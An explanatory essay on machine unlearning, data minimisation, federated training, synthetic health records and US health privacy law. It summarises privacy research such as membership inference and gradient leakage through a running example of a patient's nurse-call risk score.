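Deleting a whole model can be excessive. If a hospital wrongly included 20 patients among the 10,000 used to train a useful model, deleting the model could harm people who need the nurse calls it prompts. Machine unlearning is meant to remove only the influence of the wrongly used records.

Removing a patient's data from the health authority's table is easy. If a patient in the bottom row had an emergency admission and wants to be removed, the analysts change 200 out of 500 to 199 out of 499. In a neural network, a record used early in training changes the weights, which then affect how the network learns from every later record, so the analysts cannot remove that record's influence by subtracting a single number.

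Exact unlearning produces the kind of model that developers would have obtained if they had never used a particular record. They can do this by retraining from the beginning without the record, but that can take a lot of computation. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA that requires less. For example, developers could divide 10,000 patients at random into ten groups, train a separate model on each group and average the ten forecasts. If a patient asks for removal, they retrain only the model for that patient's group. They can also add each group's records in stages and save a copy of the model after each one, then restart from the last copy made before the patient's record was added.

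The savings shrink as requests accumulate. If ten randomly chosen patients request deletion at once, their records will be spread across an average of about 6.5 of the ten groups, so the developers have to retrain most of the models. In the researchers' experiments, SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on retail purchase records, but only 1.36 times as fast on a large collection of images. Dividing the data also hurts forecasts for rare diseases. If 50 patients have a certain disease, each of the ten models is trained on only about five of them.

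Approximate unlearning adjusts the finished model instead of retraining it. For some models, it comes with a guarantee similar to differential privacy, which also uses ε and δ but compares the adjusted model with one retrained without the record. If both numbers are small, nobody can reliably tell the two models apart. In 2019 Guo and colleagues showed how to provide this guarantee for models that add up weighted features, as many forecasting models do.

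Large neural networks rarely come with such a guarantee. A common method meant to remove the influence of unwanted records reverses the usual training on them, changing the weights so that the model predicts those records worse. Developers then train the model a little more on the other records to restore its accuracy.

### How removed information survives

Developers often use membership inference to test whether unlearning has worked. If it has, the attack should be no better at recognising the removed records than records the model was never trained on. In *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations to Avoid a False Sense of Privacy* (2024), Hayes and colleagues showed that the usual tests are too weak. Attacks tailored to each record found more traces of the removed data, and some unlearning methods made certain records easier to detect than before.

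Information can also remain in a model's weights after it stops appearing in the model's answers. Deeb and Roger (2024) tried to remove a set of facts from language models, then retrained the models on some of those facts. Accuracy on the other facts, which the retraining did not include, returned to 88% of its original level, so those facts were evidently still in the weights.

Routine compression can restore information that unlearning removed. Developers often round a model's weights so that it takes up less memory. If unlearning changes a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, rounding to one decimal place turns both values into 0.5 and the change disappears. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang and colleagues found that models subjected to unlearning methods designed to preserve their usefulness retained an average of 21% of the unwanted knowledge before heavy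 rounding and 83% after it. A hospital could test a model, find almost none of the removed information, and then restore most of it by compressing the model to run on a cheaper computer.

Even exact unlearning can expose someone if an attacker has the model from both before and after the deletion. Anyone who saw the health authority's table change from 200 out of 500 to 199 out of 499 would know that the person who left had an emergency admission. In *Unlearned but Not Forgotten*, Wu and colleagues (2025) attacked language models in the same way, comparing a model's answers before and after exact unlearning to work out what had been removed. In some cases they extracted twice as much of the removed text as they could from the old model alone. The attack also worked on a simulated set of medical diagnoses. Openly released models are especially vulnerable because people who have downloaded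 the old version can keep it.

Deleting some patients' records can also affect the privacy of others. In *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022), Carlini and colleagues removed the training records most exposed to membership inference and retrained the model. Other records that had been safe then became exposed. For example, if a dataset has only two patients with a rare disease and one patient's record is deleted, the other becomes an isolated case, which models tend to memorise.

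One of the more promising repairs is to train a new model on the outputs of the adjusted one, without reusing its weights. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues found that such a model could resist relearning the unwanted data about as well as a model retrained without it, using 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining takes. For a small forecasting model, full retraining usually takes so little computing power that it is the better choice.

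### Copies and scores outside the model

Suppose Marta persuades her clinic to delete the record of her missed check-up. The regional authority still has the linked file, and its backups may contain older versions. An analyst may have saved part of the file as a spreadsheet, as happened with the Medicaid data that immigration officials later had trouble finding. Marta's score of 40% may be on the nurse's call list and in an insurer's database. If the insurer has used the score to train a second model, deleting the model that produced the score will not affect the insurer's model.

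Under the GDPR, an organisation that has to erase someone's data must also tell everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB notes that this duty may apply when a developer has passed on a model that contains personal data. To carry it out, the authority needs to have recorded where every file, score and version of the model went. It doesn't have to tell a buyer of the anonymised table, because the table contains no personal data.

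Deleting Marta's record would also barely change how the model scores her. If she was one of the 300 people in the bottom row who had no emergency admission, the share of people in that row who had one would rise from 40% to 40.1%. Anyone who knew about her missed appointments and uncollected prescription could still look up the row and give her almost the same score.

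## Using less data, and what it costs in accuracy

Once copies of Marta's record have spread through files, scores and models, nobody can easily delete them all. Data minimisation avoids some of this trouble by keeping unneeded data out from the start. The GDPR requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for a purpose. This requirement is hard to apply to a forecasting model, which can work with almost any amount of data and usually does slightly better with more, so somebody has to decide how much accuracy is enough.

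### Measuring how much data a forecast needs

An organisation can train a model on fewer people, fewer variables (the facts recorded about each person) or a shorter period. It can also keep less detail, for example by storing an age band instead of a date of birth. The European Data Protection Board's guidance covers the level of detail as well as the volume and types of data, according to *Configurable Per-Query Data Minimization for Privacy-Compliant Web APIs* (2022).

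One way to make the rule measurable is to look for the smallest dataset that works nearly as well as the full one:

choose the smallest S for which error(S) ≤ error(full data) + α

S is a selection of people, variables and years, and α is the largest loss of accuracy the organisation will accept. Analysts measure both errors on people whose records they left out of training.

Suppose the health authority's nurse has time to call 500 of 10,000 current patients, and 800 of the 10,000 will have an emergency admission. The error is the number of those 800 whom the nurse does not call. The authority decides that it can accept missing ten more than it would with the full data, and its analysts get these invented results:

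| Patients in the training data | Variables | Years of records | Recorded values | Emergency patients among the 500 called |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 5 | 2,000,000 | 250 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 5 | 300,000 | 247 |
| 10,000 | 6 | 1 | 60,000 | 243 |
| 4,000 | 6 | 1 | 24,000 | 241 |
| 2,000 | 6 | 1 | 12,000 | 228 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 | 20,000 | 200 |

The fourth row shows the smallest dataset that stays within the margin. It uses 1.2% of the recorded values, but nine patients who would otherwise have received a call don't get one. Statistics alone can't determine whether that loss is acceptable. Nine missed calls might lead to nine avoidable ambulance journeys, whereas a shop that sent nine fewer useful advertisements would lose almost nothing.

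Results like these are plausible because extra data usually improves accuracy less and less. Biega and Finck cite evidence of this from personalised search, translation and image recognition. Suppose a model's error is 10% plus one divided by the square root of the number of patients. Going from 2,500 patients to 10,000 cuts the error from 12% to 11%, but adding another 30,000 cuts it only to 10.5%.

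The authority has to collect the full data to prove that it didn't need them. To avoid this problem, Shanmugam and colleagues proposed a method in 2021 that uses the data collected so far to predict how much the model would improve with more data, and stops the collection when the expected gain is too small.

Calculating how much data is enough also requires a fixed purpose. Nearly every variable helps to predict something, so for a model like Foresight, which forecasts any medical event, the smallest sufficient dataset may be close to the full one. If an organisation can define its purpose as broadly as it likes, it can therefore satisfy data minimisation while giving up little data.

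### Who bears the loss of accuracy

Biega and colleagues (2020), in *Operationalizing the Legal Principle of Data Minimization for Personalization*, tested data minimization on recommendation systems, which can work without personal data but may work better with it. They gave the systems only some of each user's past ratings of films or places and measured how much worse the recommendations became. The loss in quality was often small on average, but much larger for some users than for others.

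The same could happen with the nurse's calls. Suppose that 20 of the 250 emergency patients the nurse reaches with the full data have sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder, and that the nurse reaches only 12 of them with the smaller dataset. Patients with the disease would lose 40% of their useful calls, while everyone else would lose one out of 230. The total loss would be nine patients, which is within an overall margin of ten, so a check of the total alone would not detect the difference between the groups.

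Biega and colleagues therefore also considered a stricter definition, under which the system must reach a target accuracy for each user. This is fairer, but it can require more data from people with unusual tastes or illnesses, who are often the easiest to identify. An accuracy margin for each large group would be a reasonable compromise. To check that the system stays within it, the authority would need to know who belongs to which group. Biega and Finck warn that removing sensitive facts makes it harder to test a system for unfairness, so the authority could keep ethnicity in a separate file that only its auditors may use.

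### Why a smaller dataset can still leak

The variables that remain in a dataset can reveal one that was deleted. If the authority removes "has diabetes" but keeps insulin prescriptions, anyone who sees the file can infer the missing diagnosis. In *The Data Minimization Principle in Machine Learning*, Ganesh, Tran and colleagues (2024) used optimisation methods to remove as many values as possible while keeping a model accurate, then tested whether attackers could identify people or reconstruct what was missing. The privacy gains were often smaller than the amount of deleted data would suggest, because the methods selected values for their usefulness to the model without accounting for how much they revealed.

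Training on fewer people's records can make leaks worse for those who remain. A model trained on 1,000 patients is more likely to memorise their records than one trained on 200,000, as Stibbe and colleagues' test with random labels showed. Patients left out are safer because their records are not in the training data, so the authority has to weigh a small risk to many people against a larger risk to a few.

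Reducing detail can work better if developers measure the privacy risk directly. In *From Principle to Practice* (2023), Staab, Jovanović and colleagues had an organisation choose coarse categories before collecting any data, so that its clients would never hand over their exact details. They simulated several kinds of attacker trying to recover personal facts from the coarse data. A method that accounted for both accuracy and these attacks did better than the simpler methods they compared it with. This suggests that an organisation claiming to have minimised its data should report both accuracy and what an attacker can still learn.

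### Thousands of variables and little gain

The best-known test of whether rich records improve forecasts of people's lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik and colleagues reported in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a study of American children born around 2000, many to unmarried parents. Researchers had collected 12,942 variables on 4,242 families by visiting or calling them repeatedly until the child was nine. The organisers gave 160 teams these data, along with six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. The teams had to predict these outcomes for families whose results the organisers had withheld.

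The organisers scored predictions with R², which is 0 for a model that always predicts the average and 1 for a perfect one. The best entries scored only about 0.2 for school grades and material hardship, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did nearly as well. It used the mother's education, marital status and race or ethnicity when the child was born, plus an earlier measure of the outcome, such as the child's school performance at age nine.

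The result is strong evidence against collecting everything in case it proves useful, but about 2,100 families is a small number for learning what thousands of variables mean. A larger study might have found patterns that the teams could not. Lundberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 40 of the families for *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*. They concluded that some unpredictability should be expected even with large datasets and complex models, because some important events go unrecorded or happen after the forecast.

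PreFer, a Dutch competition described by Sivak and colleagues in 2024, was designed to separate the value of more variables from the value of more people. Teams used data up to 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child in the following three years. One part of the competition used a survey panel that asked a few thousand people many questions about their lives and attitudes, including whether they expected to have children. The other used population registers, which cover nearly everyone but contain no opinions or plans. If one answer about expecting children predicts births better than years of linked records on jobs and addresses, an organisation could ask people directly, explain why it is asking, and avoid using the registers.

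### When more records do help

Medical forecasts can gain much more from large datasets than eviction forecasts can. *Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale* describes models trained on the records of 118 million American patients. Their predictions improved steadily as the researchers increased the data, model size and computing power together. Diseases follow more regular patterns than evictions do, and a large dataset contains enough cases of uncommon diseases for a model to learn from.

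But a model trained on more people doesn't necessarily need more facts about each of them. Hippisley-Cox and colleagues used the records of 7.9 million patients in England to develop QRISK3, a formula for the risk of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. A doctor needs only about twenty facts to use it. The large training set made the formula's weights reliable, and a patient who wants a score doesn't have to share a full medical history.

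A hospital with enough patients of its own may gain little accuracy from using other hospitals' records. Burkhart, Solo and colleagues (2026), in *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records*, studied 122,251 intensive care stays in three American health systems. Their models used the first 24 hours of a stay to predict 12 later events, such as death or the need for a ventilator. Models trained and tested within one system had an average AUC of 0.810, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Pooling the records of all three raised it to 0.816. Shared training helped most at hospitals with little data, and a hospital's own model became competitive with it at about 3,000 training examples.

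Sending a trained model to another hospital was also a fairly good substitute for sending records. The average AUC fell from 0.810 to 0.785 when a model moved to a different health system. For a more conventional kind of model, it fell from 0.793 to 0.715, so how well this option works depends heavily on the method.

### Forecasts of totals

Planners often don't need to know anything about a particular person. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 appointments next week and patients usually miss 8% of them. It can expect about 80 missed appointments. If patients decide independently, the standard deviation (the typical size of the error) is √(1,000 × 0.08 × 0.92), or about 8.6 appointments.

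Suppose the clinic buys a perfect scoring model and learns that 500 of these patients have a 2% chance of missing their appointment and the other 500 have a 14% chance. It still expects 80 missed appointments, and the standard deviation falls only to √(500 × 0.02 × 0.98 + 500 × 0.14 × 0.86), or about 8.4. The scores would help a nurse decide whom to call but would be of little use to a manager deciding how many staff should work that week.

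Real weeks differ more than this because of holidays or bad weather, but the clinic can allow for those with past totals. Epidemiologists use totals in a similar way. Cramer and colleagues (2022) evaluated forecasts of weekly Covid deaths in American states, which researchers could make and check without seeing any patient's file. A combination of many teams' forecasts was the most consistently accurate. Errors were three to five times as large for forecasts 20 weeks ahead as for forecasts one week ahead.

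Totals expose people less than individual-level data do, but someone still has to hold the individual records and count them. Very small totals can reveal a person, and publishers can limit that risk by merging small groups or adding noise under differential privacy. A government can also use accurate totals to find a whole community, as the US Army did when it used the 1940 census to locate neighbourhoods with many residents of Japanese ancestry. Merging small groups or adding noise would not have hidden those neighbourhoods.

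### Bringing researchers to the records

If a model needs individual-level data, its developers may still be able to train it without receiving a copy. Foresight's team did this in a secure research environment, which releases only checked results. OpenSAFELY, which Williamson and colleagues used to study Covid deaths, also removes the need to browse patients' histories. Researchers write their programs using artificial data, and the system then runs the programs on the real records.

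Two tables that each look harmless when checked can together expose a patient who left between the two counts, as when the health authority's figure changed from 200 out of 500 to 199 out of 499. Staff therefore have to compare new results with old ones as well as look for small numbers.

A trained model is harder to check than a table because nobody can tell what it reveals by reading its weights. Some models contain real records by design. A support vector machine, a common type of classifier, usually stores the training cases nearest the boundary between two classes and compares new people with them. A researcher who took the model file out of a secure environment would also take those people's data. Jefferson, Liley and colleagues recommended in their *GRAIMATTER Green Paper* (2022) that secure environments simulate attacks on a model before releasing it.

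The protection also depends on how people run the environment. medConfidential's complaint about the download function on UK Biobank's platform gives regulators good reason to test what data can leave an environment before relying on what it is called. A well-run environment costs money and slows researchers down, but it keeps all the detail in the records, so the forecasts lose no accuracy.

### Sending weights instead of records

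In federated training, each hospital keeps its patient records, trains a copy of a model on them, and sends the changed weights to a central server. The server averages the weights, giving more influence to hospitals with more data, and sends the result back for another round of training.

Burkhart and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as training on pooled records. Most of the improvement came within five to ten rounds. One way of combining the weights did much worse than the other two they tried. Medical experts had first mapped the three systems' records to a common format, which can take a lot of work that an accuracy comparison does not measure.

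The updates the hospitals send can reveal patients' data. A simple model might add up weighted variables and a constant. When it learns from one patient, the constant changes in proportion to (forecast − outcome), and each weight changes in proportion to (forecast − outcome) × the patient's value for that variable. If Marta's forecast was 0.4 and she did have an emergency, which counts as 1, the update to the constant is proportional to −0.6 and the update to the weight for age is proportional to −0.6 × 58, or −34.8. Anyone who sees both updates can divide the second by the first to get her age, and can work out every other variable the same way.

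In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Zhu, Liu and Han reconstructed training images and text from the updates of neural networks that had learned from a few examples at a time. Reconstruction is far more difficult when each update combines many patients, as hospitals' updates normally do. Hospitals can also use encryption that shows the server only the sum of their updates. This hides each hospital's contribution but not what the finished model has memorised, so the developers still need to test the model or train it with differential privacy.

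### Releasing artificial patients

A hospital can also train a generator, a model that learns the patterns in real records and produces records of imaginary patients, and then share only the imaginary records. But if the generator has copied an unusual patient too closely, the shared file effectively contains that patient's real record without the name. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022) tested several generators in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day* and found that they offered no better trade-off between privacy and usefulness than older anonymisation methods. Unusual people often remained exposed, and it was hard to predict which ones.

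Synthetic patients may also be misleading. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, tested four kinds of generator on a dataset of 50,000 people with a known five-year risk of heart disease. All four reproduced the overall spread of variables such as age and weight, but none also preserved the differences between groups, the size of each risk factor's effect and the relationships between variables.

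The researchers measured the error in a model's risk forecasts with a score that is 0 when forecast and actual risks rise at the same rate. Across everyone, a model trained on synthetic data from the best generator scored 0.05, slightly better than the 0.07 of a model trained on the original data. But when they divided people into five groups by how poor their neighbourhood was, the synthetic data gave errors between 0.15 and 0.35, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the original. A developer who checked only the overall score would have missed that the model trained on synthetic data was less reliable for all five groups.

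The original dataset was itself simulated from Australian health statistics, so the test doesn't show how well the generators would work on real hospital records, which are messier and probably harder to imitate. Synthetic records are still useful for teaching, or for writing a program that will later run on real data in a secure environment, because small errors in the records don't hurt anyone in those uses.

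Secure environments, federated training and synthetic records restrict where the data go, but not what people do with the finished model. An employer could still run a depression detector on job interviews even if no recording ever left the psychiatric hospitals that trained it.

### The American "minimum necessary" rule

HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, has its own data minimisation rule. Hospitals, insurers and their contractors must make reasonable efforts to limit the health information they use, share or request to the minimum necessary for the purpose. They may not use a patient's entire medical record unless they can specifically justify it. The rule has large exceptions, including sharing between doctors for treatment, disclosures the patient has authorised and disclosures required by another law. It sets no accuracy target, so a hospital that trains a model to improve its services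 decides for itself how many variables it needs.

Whether HIPAA protects health data also depends on which organisation holds them. The Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, gives the example of a list of prescriptions, which the law protects at a pharmacy but not in an app that finds discount coupons for the same drugs. In 2023 the FTC fined one such company, GoodRx, $1.5 million for sharing users' health information with Facebook and Google. The FTC had to rely on consumer protection law because HIPAA did not apply.

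Senator Bill Cassidy introduced a bill, S.3097, in November 2025 to close this gap. The original text of U.S. Congress' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025) would direct the health department to write privacy rules, including "minimum necessary requirements", for companies outside HIPAA that decide how to use identifiable health information. On AI, section 7 would require only nonbinding guidance, published within a year of the bill becoming law, on how the minimum necessary standard applies to data used for machine learning.

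The Senate health committee replaced that text before approving the bill by 22 votes to 0 on 30 July 2026. It sent the amended version, U.S. Congress' *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026), to the full Senate on 4 August. The department would now have to write binding rules instead of guidance, covering the data developers use to build and test AI models and the data those models receive in operation. It would have to review the rules at least every three years, according to *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Alston & Bird. Covering operation matters because a rule about training alone would not limit how much of Marta's history a company feeds into a finished model to score her.

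The amended bill would also forbid companies from collecting or keeping more health information than is reasonably necessary, with exceptions that include research overseen by an ethics board. It would bar them from selling or transferring the information to government bodies without a warrant, subpoena or similar order. Alston & Bird add that it would require an expert to assess whether records are properly de-identified, instead of letting companies remove a fixed list of details. That would be an improvement for medical histories, because a few dates can identify someone even when the record doesn't name them.

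The full Senate, the House of Representatives and the president must still approve the bill. The department has amended HIPAA's privacy rule to promote the sharing of records to coordinate patients' care, effective 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by Congress's auditors. Better coordination could help someone like Marta, whose clinic and pharmacy each see only part of the problem, but it also gives more people access to fuller records.

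If S.3097 passes, the officials who write the AI regulations will have the hardest work. A rule that only repeats the words "minimum necessary" would let each developer decide what it needs. A more useful rule would require developers to name the decision that a model supports, test whether smaller datasets keep accuracy within a stated margin, and report the results for the groups most likely to lose accuracy. Regulators could then ask a developer to justify its use of the other thirty-four variables.
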